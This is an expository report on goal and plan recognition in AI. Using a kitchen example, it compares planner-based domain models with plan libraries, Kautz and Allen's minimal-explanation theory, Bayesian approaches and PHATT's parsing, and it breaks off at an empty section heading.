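# Plan libraries, planners and the passive observer in goal and plan recognition

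## The recognition problem and the knowledge an observer needs

Goal and plan recognition is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with inferring what an agent is trying to do, and how, from some of its actions. The agent whose goal or plan is unknown is called the actor, and the system that infers it is the observer. The actor may be a cook, a robot, a student working through a physics problem or an intruder moving through a computer network. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that assists a factory worker. The worker is assembling one of several products, each with its own sequence of steps, and the robot has to infer the next step as early as possible to be of much help. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) lists other uses, including help for disabled people, workplace safety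 and smart homes.

Researchers often describe recognition as planning in reverse. A planner starts from a goal and searches for actions that would reach it, while an observer starts from actions and searches for a goal that would explain them. The observer's inference is abductive, meaning that it goes from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it, so the conclusion can be wrong even when every observation is right.

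An observer cannot recognize an actor's goal or plan from the actions alone. It also needs a prior account of what the actor might want and which actions serve which goals. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) names plan libraries and domain models as the two most common forms of this knowledge. A plan library stores descriptions of the plans an actor may follow. A domain model describes the possible states of the world and the requirements, effects and cost of each action, and a planning algorithm can use it to build plans when the observer needs them.

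### A small kitchen, and why a goal is less than a plan

Suppose an actor in a kitchen wants one of three things: tea, coffee or noodles. Every action costs 1.

- Tea takes fill-kettle, boil-kettle, get-teabag, pour, at a cost of 4.
- Coffee takes fill-kettle, boil-kettle, get-filter, get-grounds, pour, at a cost of 5.
- Noodles take get-noodles, add-water, microwave-bowl, at a cost of 3. The actor can also make them with fill-kettle, boil-kettle, get-noodles, pour, at a cost of 4.

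The actor can instead heat the water for either drink in the microwave. The steps fill-jug, microwave-jug and carry-jug then replace the two kettle steps, which brings tea to 5 and coffee to 6.

In goal recognition, the observer infers which candidate goal the actor is pursuing, where the candidate goals are those the observer considers possible. In plan recognition, the observer also infers the actor's course of action. If the observer sees only get-teabag, the goal is clearly tea, but the observer can't yet tell whether the water will come from the kettle or the jug. Knowing the goal is enough for an observer that wants to fetch the milk, but one that wants to know whether the microwave will be free also needs to infer the plan.

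Identifying an actor's whole plan also identifies the goal. Masters and Vered (2021) make this point in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind recognition systems, and ask authors to keep the terms "goal recognition" and "plan recognition" apart. Authors often haven't done so. For example, the best-known paper on recognition with planners has "plan recognition" in its title but is about inferring goals. In *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial, Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) separate the tasks by their output. Goal recognition returns a label, perhaps with a probability, while plan recognition returns a structure that can include the tasks the actor has finished and those still to come. They also include activity recognition, which labels stretches of noisy sensor data, such as the plays in a football video, and often supplies the symbols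 that the other two tasks take as input.

### The standard problem

Most work with domain models follows the formulation in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009), which consists of a domain model, an initial state, a set of candidate goals, and a sequence of observations in the order they occurred.

The domain model starts from a set of facts that may or may not hold, which planning researchers call fluents. A state is the set of fluents that hold at a given moment. Each action *a* has preconditions Pre(*a*), which must hold before the actor can perform it, and effects, which come as a list of fluents it makes true, Add(*a*), and a list it makes false, Del(*a*). The actor can perform *a* in state *s* only if *s* contains all of Pre(*a*), and the next state is then

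s′ = (s ∪ Add(a)) \ Del(a).

This notation goes back to STRIPS, a planning system that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. A goal is also a set of fluents, and any state that contains them all satisfies it. A plan is a sequence of actions that the actor can perform from the initial state to reach a state satisfying the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost, so when every action costs 1, the optimal plans are the shortest.

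The kitchen needs twelve actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| fill-kettle | none | kettle-full |
| boil-kettle | kettle-full | hot-cupful, hot-bowlful |
| fill-jug | none | jug-full |
| microwave-jug | jug-full | jug-hot |
| carry-jug | jug-hot | hot-cupful |
| get-teabag | none | teabag-in |
| get-filter | none | filter-in |
| get-grounds | filter-in | grounds-in |
| get-noodles | none | noodles-in |
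| add-water | noodles-in | bowl-wet |
| microwave-bowl | bowl-wet | noodles-ready |
| pour | hot-cupful | tea-ready if teabag-in; coffee-ready if grounds-in; noodles-ready if noodles-in and hot-bowlful |

All of these fluents are false in the initial state. The candidate goals are tea-ready, coffee-ready and noodles-ready. The jug holds only a cupful, which is too little for noodles, so boiling the kettle has an effect that carrying the jug lacks. Pouring has conditional effects because its result depends on what is already in the cup or bowl. No action makes any fluent false, so every delete list is empty.

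No row of the table describes a plan, but a planner that works from the table will find the plans above, with the same costs, and also orderings missing from the list. Get-teabag has no preconditions, so the actor can fetch the teabag before filling the kettle, between filling and boiling, or after boiling. Tea therefore has three optimal plans. Coffee has six, because the filter and grounds steps can interleave with the two kettle steps in any way, as long as the filter comes before the grounds.

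The model also allows an actor who wants tea to fetch noodles, fill the jug, ignore both and then make tea. As Meneguzzi and Pereira note, irrelevant actions can give a goal infinitely many plans, so an observer with a domain model needs a rule for which plans to treat as plausible. That rule is based on costs, and usually assumes that the actor is rational. According to Masters and Vered, some authors use "rational" to mean that the actor follows only optimal plans, and others to mean that it prefers lower-cost plans without always finding the one with the lowest cost. In both cases, the observer normally uses its own cost figures. An actor who knows that the kettle is broken will therefore look wasteful to an observer who doesn't, even though it is doing the best it can.

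Under Ramírez and Geffner's definition, a plan satisfies the observations if it contains every observed action in the observed order, with gaps allowed. Formally, a plan a₁, …, aₙ satisfies the observations o₁, …, oₘ if there is a strictly increasing function *f* from observation positions to plan positions such that the action at position *f*(*j*) is oⱼ. The kettle plan for tea satisfies the sequence fill-kettle, pour, with *f*(1) = 1 and *f*(2) = 4, but not the sequence pour, fill-kettle. Because gaps are allowed, an observer can work from a few actions of a long plan.

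The answer to a recognition problem can take several forms. The 2009 formulation filters the candidate goals, keeping only those with an optimal plan that fits the observations. Other systems rank the goals by a score or give each a probability. Meneguzzi and Pereira point out that a filter may eliminate every goal if the observations contain errors, and may eliminate none if there are very few observations.

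### What reaches the observer

Observations can be missing or false, and the literature's terms do not clearly separate the two. An observation is missing when the actor did something relevant and the observer has no record of it. For example, a camera that covers the counter but not the sink does not record fill-kettle. An observation is false when the record contains something that did not happen, as when the camera software reports get-filter but the actor took a teabag. The gaps in *f* allow for missing observations but not false ones, because a plan must contain every recorded action to fit.

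Masters and Vered found that authors use "noise" both for false observations and for wasteful behaviour that really occurred. If an actor fills the jug, changes its mind and boils the kettle, the observations are accurate but the plan is suboptimal. A method that tolerates such detours may not tolerate false observations from a faulty camera, so claims to "handle noise" need careful reading. Masters and Vered report similar confusion over "partial observability", which can mean that whole events are missing from the sequence or that each observation conveys only part of the state.

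The observer may see fluents rather than actions, for example that the water is hot, without seeing who heated it or how. Ramírez and Geffner fit this into the same scheme by adding a dummy action whose precondition and effect are both the observed fluent. They also have the modeller delete from the domain any action that the observer would certainly have noticed but that does not appear in the record, which removes every plan that depends on it. Suppose the microwave beeps loudly enough for the observer to hear it from the next room. If the observer hears no beep, the jug is ruled out and noodles can be made only with the kettle.

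How much the observer cannot see varies a great deal between test problems. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) included their own kitchen problem, in which the observer had to tell whether somebody was preparing breakfast, lunch or dinner. Of the 63 possible actions, the observer could see the 32 that involved taking an object and the 4 that involved using an appliance. The other 27, which were higher-level activities such as making cereal, were hidden.

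In offline recognition, the observer has the entire sequence of observations before it begins. In online recognition, the observations arrive one at a time, and the observer revises its answer after each. Any offline method can run online by restarting at every new observation, though the repeated computation adds up. Helping the actor generally requires online recognition, since an answer is of little use once the actor has finished.

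### The actor's attitude to being watched

Observers also differ in what they assume about how the actor responds to them. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, credits Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981) with the terms "keyhole" and "intended" recognition. In keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer or unaffected by it, and makes tea as it would if alone. In intended recognition, the actor arranges its behaviour to make its purpose easy to read, for example by holding up the coffee tin before opening it.

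In adversarial recognition, the actor tries to keep the observer from inferring its goal or plan. An actor who means to finish the last of the coffee might fetch a teabag in full view, then take the grounds when nobody is looking. Masters and Vered call this case "deceptive", and Meneguzzi and Pereira call it "obstructed". It makes both the observations and the assumption that actors choose efficient plans less reliable. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, remark that hostile actors violate a primary assumption of most earlier work, that the observer sees every action the actor performs.

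In this report, "adversarial" describes an actor who works against the inference itself. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, use the word for an actor whose goals oppose the observer's. A thief who has not noticed the camera is adversarial in their sense, but recognizing the thief's plan is still keyhole recognition.

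Keyhole recognition is by far the most common assumption, because it lets the observer take the actions at face value. None of the three terms specifies whether the observer may act to see more, and Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming it may not.

### Weighing the candidates

When several goals fit, the observer needs a way to prefer one to another. Most systems that use probabilities rely on Bayes' rule:

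P(G | O) = P(O | G) · P(G) / P(O).

P(G) is the prior, the probability of goal G before any observation. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of the observations O if the actor is pursuing G. P(G | O) is the posterior, the probability of G given those observations. P(O) is the same for every goal and only makes the posteriors add up to 1. The observer's belief is its probability distribution over what it cannot see, in this case the goal.

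The likelihood is where knowledge about plans enters. A goal produces observations only by way of some plan π, so

P(O | G) = Σ P(O | π) · P(π | G), summed over the plans π.

Ramírez and Geffner set P(O | π) to 1 if the plan π satisfies the observations O and to 0 if it doesn't. The likelihood of O under a goal is then the total probability of that goal's plans that satisfy O.

A kitchen example with invented numbers shows how priors and likelihoods combine. The priors are 0.5 for tea, 0.3 for coffee and 0.2 for noodles. An actor who wants either drink uses the kettle nine times in ten, and one who wants noodles uses it one time in ten. If the observer sees boil-kettle, the likelihoods are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying them by the priors gives 0.45, 0.27 and 0.02, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.74, gives about 61 percent for tea, 36 for coffee and 3 for noodles. With equal priors,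 tea and coffee would tie at about 47 percent, because an actor is equally likely to boil the kettle for either.

With the same numbers, an observer can be certain of the actor's goal and still be unsure of its plan. If the only observation is get-teabag, and the actor never fetches anything it doesn't need, the posterior is 1 for tea but only 0.9 for the kettle method.

In practice, Meneguzzi and Pereira found, virtually no system for recognition with planners uses unequal priors, and they connect this with vulnerability to deception. Masters and Vered note that the choice of prior is also ambiguous in online recognition. After each observation, a system can use its latest posterior as the new prior, or it can keep the original prior and re-evaluate the whole sequence, and the two procedures may give different results. P(π | G) is harder to obtain than the prior. The designer of a library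 can attach probabilities to its entries, whereas Ramírez and Geffner derive their likelihoods from plan costs.

### The same kitchen as a plan library

A plan library is usually a task hierarchy. Complete tasks, such as making tea, sit at the top and split into smaller tasks and finally into actions that the observer might see. Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, describe libraries as AND/OR graphs. The actor must carry out all the children of an AND node, possibly with some freedom over their order, but only one child of an OR node.

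Zhang and colleagues name two standard notations. A hierarchical task network, or HTN, lists tasks, the ways of splitting each into subtasks, and the constraints among those subtasks, such as which must come first. A grammar expresses the hierarchy as production rules, in the way that a linguist's grammar splits a sentence into phrases and words. The grammar is context-free if every rule has a single task on its left-hand side, so that the ways of expanding a task never depend on what surrounds it. The kitchen's library has four rules:

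```
make-tea      →  heat-water  get-teabag  pour
make-coffee   →  heat-water  get-filter  get-grounds  pour
make-noodles  →  get-noodles  add-water  microwave-bowl
heat-water    →  fill-kettle  boil-kettle
```

Replacing heat-water with its two steps turns the first rule into the kettle plan for tea. The rules generate only three plans, one for each goal, using the kettle method for the drinks and the microwave method for noodles. They also fix the order, so the actor heats the water for a drink before adding anything to the cup. An HTN could drop this ordering constraint. In their tutorial, Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a rule that splits making breakfast into making a drink and making food, without ordering the two.

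A library of this kind depends on the assumption that its designer knows the domain completely. Kautz recommends it for domains where the designer can list in advance every way of achieving a goal, and so for stereotyped rather than idiosyncratic behaviour. He kept the assumption deliberately, because a system that can also invent plans by chaining preconditions to effects faces infinitely many of them, and he did not yet have a way to control that search.

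An observer can use either a plan library or a domain model to find which goals have a plan that fits the observations, but the plans come from different places. The table below lists the goals that remain under each for a few short observation sequences. The domain model has two columns because the result depends on which plans count. One column allows all plans in which the actor needs every step, and the other allows only optimal plans.

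| Observed | Plan library | Domain model, no step to spare | Domain model, optimal plans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| get-filter | coffee | coffee | coffee |
| fill-kettle | tea, coffee | tea, coffee, noodles | tea, coffee |
| get-teabag, boil-kettle | none | tea | tea |
| microwave-jug | none | tea, coffee | none |
| fill-kettle, get-noodles | none | noodles | none |

An entry of "none" means that no single plan fits. With the library, an observer that allows the actor two goals at once could read the last row as the start of both a drink and a bowl of noodles. Leaving noodles out of the second row is right if nobody in the household ever makes them with the kettle. In that case, the library contains a fact about these people that the table of actions does not.

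The library also has structure that a planner's output lacks. After fill-kettle, an observer with the library can report that the actor is partway through heat-water, that boil-kettle should come next, and that heat-water belongs to either make-tea or make-coffee. A planner working from the domain model returns flat sequences of actions, in which heating water is not a unit. Extending either description takes about the same effort in a kitchen this small. The microwave method for drinks takes three actions in the domain model, and one more rule for heat-water would add it to the library for both tea and coffee.

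## How Kautz and Allen explained actions by the fewest known plans

The rules in a plan library specify which actions each plan involves. Making tea involves filling the kettle, but someone who fills a kettle isn't necessarily making tea, so an observer needs more than these rules to infer the plan from an action. In "Generalized Plan Recognition" (1986), Henry Kautz and James Allen proposed that the observer look for the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for everything it saw. The paper has framed the discussion of plan recognition ever since, according to Goldman, Geib and Miller in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (1999). Kautz developed the theory in his doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* (Kautz, 1987), and in his 1991 chapter, the source of most of the examples below.

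Some earlier researchers had the observer search for a plan that entails the observed actions. Kautz objects that often no such plan exists. A plan to buy food at a supermarket entails going to some supermarket, but not walking to the A&P on Franklin Street, which is what the observer sees. Others reversed the rules, so that an action "may" imply any plan containing it, but this produced enormous numbers of candidates with no principle for choosing among them. Kautz instead added the observer's assumptions as premises and used ordinary deduction from there. If several plans remain possible, the observer concludes only what they have in common.

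### The event hierarchy

Kautz uses the word "event" for plans and actions alike and arranges them in an event hierarchy, which is his form of plan library. Two relations hold it together. One is kind-of, which he calls abstraction: making spaghetti is a kind of making noodles. The other is step-of, or decomposition: making noodles is a step of making a pasta dish. In logical notation, with ⊃ for "implies" and ∧ for "and", they look like this:

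```
MakeSpaghetti(x)  ⊃  MakeNoodles(x)
MakePastaDish(x)  ⊃  MakeNoodles(step1(x)) ∧ MakeSauce(step2(x))
                     ∧ Boil(step3(x)) ∧ constraints
```

Here step1(x) is the event that fills the first role in x. The numbers are only labels, and any ordering comes from the constraints. These require that the boiling follows the noodle-making, that the same cook performs every step, and that the noodles in the pot are the ones the cook made. A specific event inherits the steps of the general one and can narrow them, so spaghetti marinara is a pasta dish whose noodles are spaghetti and whose sauce is marinara.

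Kautz's small cooking hierarchy contains four dishes.

| Dish | Kind of | Noodles | Sauce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti marinara | pasta dish | spaghetti | marinara |
| Spaghetti pesto | pasta dish | spaghetti | pesto |
| Fettuccine Alfredo | pasta dish | fettuccine | Alfredo |
| Chicken marinara | meat dish | none | marinara |

All four are kinds of preparing a meal. Preparing a meal is a top-level event, one that isn't a step of anything larger, and the observer stops looking for explanations when it reaches such an event. The only other top-level event in this hierarchy is washing dishes. Kautz concedes that the choice of top level may be hard to defend in general, since "stay alive" is perhaps the only event that nobody does for the sake of something else.

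### The assumptions that allow deduction

The need for assumptions is clearest in another of Kautz's examples, with four top-level events. Hiking involves going to the woods. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank, and cashing a cheque involves going to the bank. If the observer sees someone get a gun, nothing follows from these rules, not even that the person is hunting or robbing a bank. Seeing the person go to the bank as well doesn't help, because the two actions could belong to separate plans. Kautz considers adding a rule that anyone who gets a gun and goes to a bank is robbing it. He rejects the rule because it would mistake a hunter who cashes a cheque on the way for a bank robber, and because an observer that must see every step of a plan can't predict any of them.

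He adds four general assumptions instead:

- **Exhaustiveness.** The listed kinds of an event are all the kinds there are. If a cook is making a sauce that is neither Alfredo nor pesto, it is marinara.
- **Disjointness.** Two types of event don't overlap unless one is a kind of the other or the hierarchy lists something that is a kind of both. No pasta dish is a meat dish, at least until somebody adds meat ravioli.
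- **Component/use.** Every event is either top-level or a step of some event in the hierarchy. Someone who gets a gun is therefore hunting or robbing a bank.
- **Minimum cardinality.** As few top-level events occurred as the observations allow. The observer tries none, then one, then two, and adopts the first number that leads to no contradiction.

A program can compute the first three from the hierarchy before it observes anything, but the fourth depends on the observations. With the fourth, the observer can infer a robbery from the gun and the trip to the bank, because one plan explains both. If the observer learns that there was no robbery, it infers two plans instead, which must be hunting and cashing a cheque.

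### Two ambiguous observations and one dish

In the cooking example, the observer already knows that the cook won't make Alfredo sauce, perhaps because there is no cream. It then sees the cook making noodles, without knowing which kind, and reasons as follows.

1. Noodles are a step only of pasta dishes, so the cook is making a pasta dish (component/use). The observer can already predict that the cook will boil something later.
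2. The dish is spaghetti marinara, spaghetti pesto or fettuccine Alfredo (exhaustiveness).
3. Fettuccine Alfredo needs Alfredo sauce, which leaves the two spaghetti dishes. The noodles must therefore be spaghetti, though nobody reported that.
4. The observer now sees the cook making marinara sauce, which is a step of spaghetti marinara and of chicken marinara (component/use).
5. One top-level event can cover both observations, so the noodles and the sauce belong to the same dish (minimum cardinality).
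6. That dish is a pasta dish, so it is not a meat dish (disjointness). This rules out chicken marinara and leaves spaghetti marinara.

Each observation alone fits two dishes, and only one dish fits both observations. Without step 5, the cook could be making spaghetti pesto for one guest and chicken marinara for another.

The observer may also need more than one plan to explain the actions. Suppose a computer user copies the file foo to bar, copies jack to sprat, and deletes foo. In Kautz's hierarchy, a user can rename a file by copying it and deleting the original, or modify a file by making a backup copy, editing the original and deleting the backup. Either copy command could begin either plan, but no plan contains two copies, so the observer assumes two top-level events. The deletion must belong to the same plan as one of the copies. It can't be the second copy, because renaming jack would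 mean deleting jack and modifying it would mean deleting sprat, so it must be the first. Modifying foo would end with the deletion of bar, so the user must be renaming foo to bar, and a helpful system could point out that the move command does this in one step. The observer still can't tell whether the user is renaming or modifying jack.

Kautz applies the same assumptions to medical diagnosis, with diseases in place of plans and symptoms in place of actions. In his example, jaundice has several possible causes and pallor indicates anaemia or shock. If a single disease is responsible for both, it must be haemolytic anaemia. He adds that a practical diagnostic system would also have to choose tests, because it can't be "passively soaking in information, like a person reading a book". His theory doesn't cover choosing tests and uses whatever observations it is given.

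### What the deduction guarantees

Kautz also describes the permitted conclusions in terms of scenarios. A covering model is a scenario that fits the hierarchy and in which every event is top-level or part of a top-level event. A minimum covering model contains the fewest top-level events that the observations allow. The observer may conclude whatever is true in every minimum covering model.

Kautz proves that the first three assumptions are equivalent to applying circumscription to the hierarchy in three stages. Circumscription, a technique of John McCarthy's, makes as few things as possible satisfy a predicate. It does not yield the fourth assumption, because it ranks one set above another only when the first is contained in the second. It therefore gives no ranking between a scenario whose only top-level event is C and one whose top-level events are A and B.

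If the library is complete, the first three assumptions are true, so whatever the observer deduces from a single action is certain. The fourth assumption can still be false, because people do pursue two plans at once. Even with a complete library, an observer would wrongly conclude that a hunter who stops at the bank plans to rob it.

In the kitchen example, the component/use assumption lets the observer infer from fill-kettle that the actor is making tea or coffee. Both plans end with pouring, so the observer can predict that step. If it next sees get-filter, which is a step only of make-coffee, it uses the assumption of a single top-level event to conclude that the actor filled the kettle for coffee too.

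Fill-jug appears in none of the rules. Under the component/use assumption, every event that isn't top-level is a step of something in the library, which implies that nobody ever fills the jug. This contradicts the observation that somebody just did, so there is no covering model. Allowing more top-level events doesn't help, because none of them contains the step.

That failure is easy to detect, but an incomplete library can also lead the observer by valid reasoning to a false conclusion, with no sign of trouble. If the actor makes noodles with the kettle, for example, the observer has to explain fill-kettle and get-noodles with two plans, a hot drink and noodles in the microwave. Kautz's cooking hierarchy would cause a similar mistake if somebody boiled water for tea, because it includes boiling only as a step in making pasta. Adding the missing rule would fix either case, but the observer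 must then recompute its assumptions and may have to withdraw conclusions it drew from the smaller library.

Kautz recognises that people make planning errors and change their minds, and he suggests a top-level event called Error, with one variety for each observable action. Fill-jug would then count as an error. But each action on its own would support a weaker conclusion, since fill-kettle could now be explained by tea, coffee or a mistake. A second observation such as get-teabag would remove the ambiguity, because one tea plan is a smaller explanation than two errors.

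Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka use this failure to detect suspicious behaviour. Examples of attacks in an airport terminal are too rare for anyone to list the plans an attacker might follow, so they fill the library with normal behaviour only and treat a sequence with no explanation as an anomaly. The library must still contain every normal plan. If it omitted the microwave, making tea with one would count as an anomaly. Another remedy, covered in a later section, is to have a planner construct the plans that the library lacks.

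The theory is also difficult to compute. Testing whether a set of logical sentences is consistent is undecidable, meaning that no program can do it in every case, so Kautz's algorithms only approximate the theory. For each observation, his program builds a graph of the possible explanations, leading up to a top-level event. It then tries to merge the graphs by treating their top-level events as the same event. It keeps groupings that use more plans than necessary, in case a later action rules out those with fewer plans, and n observations can produce on the order of 2ⁿ groupings. Kautz suggests assuming that each new action continues the plan the actor worked on most recently, if it can, which reduces the number to the order of n.

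### Equally small explanations and Charniak and Goldman's reply

When the observer sees fill-kettle, making tea and making coffee each explain it with one top-level event. The theory therefore provides no reason to favour either, even in a household that drinks coffee only at Christmas. Goldman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a space station operator who opens an access panel and starts a generator. Both actions fit a plan to increase the power supply, and both also fit a plan to raise the oxygen level. Each explanation uses one plan, so Kautz and Allen's observer can conclude only that the operator is carrying out one or the other. Kautz acknowledges that this conclusion is too weak for some domains, where the observer needs to know the most likely plan.

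Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman argued, most fully in a 1993 article, that an observer should use Bayesian inference, because plan recognition means finding probable causes for evidence. With the earlier kitchen priors, fill-kettle no longer leaves a tie. The library rules out noodles, and tea has a probability of 62.5 percent, against 37.5 percent for coffee.

Bayes' rule also shows why the explanation with the fewest plans is usually the right choice. If every plan has a prior of 1 in 100 and actors adopt plans independently, an explanation with one plan has a prior of 1 in 100 and an explanation with two has a prior of 1 in 10,000. The smaller explanation is therefore 100 times as probable if both account for the observations equally well. When priors are very unequal, the larger explanation can be more probable. Suppose that on a given day a person goes hunting with probability 1 in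 100, cashes a cheque with probability 1 in 10, and robs a bank with probability 1 in a million. If hunting and cashing a cheque are independent, the probability of both on the same day is 1 in 1,000. That is a thousand times the probability of the robbery, which would be chosen for having the fewest plans.

The system in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) uses a knowledge base and a set of rules to construct a Bayesian network, which it evaluates to find the most probable plans. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which nodes stand for statements that may be true or false, and arrows show which statements influence which. Nodes at the top have prior probabilities, and the probabilities of the other nodes depend on the nodes pointing to them. A kitchen network would have arrows from make-tea and make-coffee to heat-water, and from heat-water to fill-kettle.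 When the observer sees fill-kettle, it sets that node to true and recalculates the probabilities of the others.

Charniak and Goldman wanted a program to understand stories, but stories can involve too many possible plans for anyone to build the whole belief network beforehand. Their *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (1990) describes a program that extends the network as it reads. On reading that Jack went to the liquor store, it adds nodes for a plan to buy liquor. It evaluates the part of the network that the new text affects, drops hypotheses that are too improbable, and extends only the rest.

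Their model can also represent how strongly an object suggests a plan. In *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (Charniak and Goldman, 1989), the example is a story that mentions a rope in a closet and then a suicide. Readers suspect that the man used the rope. Someone who knew the same two facts about a real death would draw a much weaker conclusion, because most objects near an event have nothing to do with it. The model has a parameter E for the prior probability that two things are the same, in this case the rope in the closet and the rope that a hanging would require. When the probabilities involved are small, learning of the rope multiplies the probability of a hanging by roughly

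1 + E / P(rope),

where P(rope) is the prior probability that an arbitrary object is a rope. If E is far below P(rope), the rope makes almost no difference. If they are equal, the probability doubles. Charniak and Goldman explain the higher value of E in stories by the author's choice of what to mention. If authors are *k* times as likely to mention an object that has a role in the plan, then by Bayes' rule a mentioned object is *k* times as likely to have such a role. The weight of an observation therefore depends partly on how it reached the observer.

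The probabilities are a weak point, since Charniak and Goldman would have liked to base them on statistics but had "no idea how to go about doing this". Evaluating the networks is also intractable in general, and their 1989 program was too slow to be practical. Pynadath and Wellman, in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (2000), add that a network built for a particular set of observed events suits a story but eventually becomes too large to evaluate as observations accumulate.

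Priors do not solve the problem of an incomplete library. Charniak and Goldman also build every plan from a library they assume is complete, and Kautz points out that a Bayesian analysis makes its own closed-world assumption, because its hypotheses must cover every possibility. If the observer sees fill-jug, the likelihood is 0 under every plan in the kitchen library, so P(O) is also 0 and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

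Goldman and colleagues also find that neither Kautz and Allen's model nor Charniak and Goldman's can use the fact that an action hasn't happened yet. On the space station, the oxygen plan ends when the operator starts the oxygen generator. If the operator does several other things without starting it, the power plan should become steadily more likely. Both earlier models treat the observations as a set of facts to explain and not as a process unfolding in time. They can omit the missing action or represent it as never happening, but they can't represent that the operator hasn't done it so far.

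## How PHATT and SBR parse actions against hierarchical plans

To draw a conclusion from an action that hasn't happened yet, an observer must track how far along each possible plan is. One way is to treat recognition as parsing. A parser takes a sentence and a grammar and finds which rules could have produced those words in that order. In plan recognition, the observed actions replace the words and the plan library replaces the grammar. The output is a tree with a goal at the root, subtasks below it and actions at the leaves.

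The actor usually hasn't finished, so the tree is incomplete. If the observer has seen only fill-kettle, one possible tree is:

```
make-tea
   heat-water
      fill-kettle    seen
      boil-kettle    still to come
   get-teabag        still to come
   pour              still to come
```

An explanation is a set of such trees that together account for every observation. Marc Vilain proposed the link between plan recognition and parsing in 1990. Goldman and colleagues note that he used it to study how hard Kautz and Allen's theory is to compute, and did not propose parsing as a practical method.

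### Where plans differ from sentences

Standard parsers require the words of a sentence to be in a fixed order, but the steps of a plan often have no fixed order. So far, the kitchen library has required the actor to heat the water before fetching the teabag, although people making tea can do these in either order. The version below drops that requirement and includes only the orderings that matter.

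```
make-tea      →  heat-water, get-teabag, pour
                 (pour last)
make-coffee   →  heat-water, get-filter, get-grounds, pour
                 (get-filter before get-grounds, pour last)
make-noodles  →  get-noodles, add-water, microwave-bowl
                 (in this order)
heat-water    →  fill-kettle, boil-kettle
                 (in this order)
```

An ordinary context-free grammar can't leave the order of steps open, so it needs a separate rule for each permitted order. For tea, one rule would put heat-water before get-teabag and another would put it after. Even these two rules don't cover an actor who fetches the teabag between filling the kettle and boiling it, because heat-water is a single symbol and no other step can come between the steps that make it up. The number of rules also grows quickly, and a task with five unordered steps would need 120.

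People also carry out several plans at once. Geib, Maraist and Goldman give the example of somebody minding a small child, doing laundry and cleaning the kitchen. Speakers don't alternate between the words of two sentences in this way. Someone who makes tea in four steps and noodles in three, each in a fixed order, can interleave the steps in 35 ways. Finally, standard parsers are usually designed for complete sentences, whereas an observer has often seen only the beginning of a plan.

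### The pending set

Goldman and colleagues handled these differences by modelling how an actor carries out plans. The actor first chooses goals and a method for each. These choices determine the pending set, which contains every action the actor could perform next. The actor picks one of these actions and performs it. That action then leaves the set, and any action whose prerequisites are now complete enters. An actor making tea starts with fill-kettle and get-teabag in the pending set. Once it has filled the kettle, the set contains boil-kettle and get-teabag. Pour enters only when the water is hot and the teabag is in the cup.

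The observer reasons backwards from the actions to the choices that could have produced them. Partial order needs no extra rules, because unordered steps are in the pending set together. Interleaving works the same way, since the pending set of an actor with two goals contains the next steps of both plans.

The pending set also lets the observer use the absence of an action as evidence. In the space station example, Goldman and colleagues calculate a probability of 64 percent each for the power and oxygen goals after the first two actions. These add up to more than 100 percent because the operator may have both goals. If the operator then checks the temperature instead of starting the oxygen generator, the probability of the power goal rises to 74 percent and that of the oxygen goal falls to 48 percent. If the operator then adjusts the thermostat, they change to 83 and 31 percent. Each time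 the operator passes over the oxygen generator, it becomes less likely that starting it was in the pending set.

In this model, one action can serve two plans. Suppose plan p consists of actions a, b and c, and plan q consists of a, d and e. After a, the actor may be pursuing only p, only q or both. These three possibilities are equally likely in the example, so each plan has a probability of 2/3. If the actor then does b, the probability of q falls to 1/3.

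The calculation changes if the observer performs b to help the actor. The observer's action is not evidence about what the actor wants, so p stays at 2/3. But it changes what the actor can do next, and the probability that c will follow is now 1/2. Most recognition systems of the time could not make this distinction. The observer here acts to assist, however, and not to learn more about the actor's goal.

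### How PHATT builds its explanations

Geib and Goldman's system PHATT, the Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker, recognizes plans this way. It first builds tree fragments from the library, each of which connects a task to one action that could come first in it and leaves everything else unexpanded. The kitchen needs six fragments: two for make-tea (starting with fill-kettle and get-teabag), two for make-coffee (starting with fill-kettle and get-filter), and one each for make-noodles and heat-water.

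When PHATT observes a new action, it looks for every way to fit the action into each current explanation. The action may continue a plan already in the explanation, either because it is one of the pending steps or because a fragment connects it to a pending subtask. It may also be the first step of a new plan. If the action fits in more than one way, PHATT makes a copy of the explanation for each. If it doesn't fit at all, PHATT discards the explanation.

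Fill-kettle produces two explanations, one with a tea plan and one with a coffee plan. Suppose the next observation is get-teabag. If the actor can have only one goal, the coffee explanation has no place for the teabag, and only tea is left. If the actor can have several goals, there are three explanations:

- The actor is making one tea, and both actions belong to it.
- The actor filled the kettle for coffee and fetched the teabag for a separate tea.
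- The actor is making two teas, and has filled the kettle for one and fetched the teabag for the other.

The third may look odd, but an actor can pursue the same goal twice, as anyone who makes tea for a guest does.

PHATT assigns each observation to exactly one plan, unlike the model of Goldman and colleagues. This is a problem in a real kitchen, where somebody making tea and coffee would boil the kettle once for both. Suppose the actor fills and boils the kettle, makes the tea, then adds a filter and grounds to a second cup and pours again. PHATT would have assigned the boiling to the tea plan, so the coffee plan would still lack its heat-water step and the second pour would not fit any plan. The designer would have to add a rule for making both drinks from one kettle.

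### The weight of an explanation

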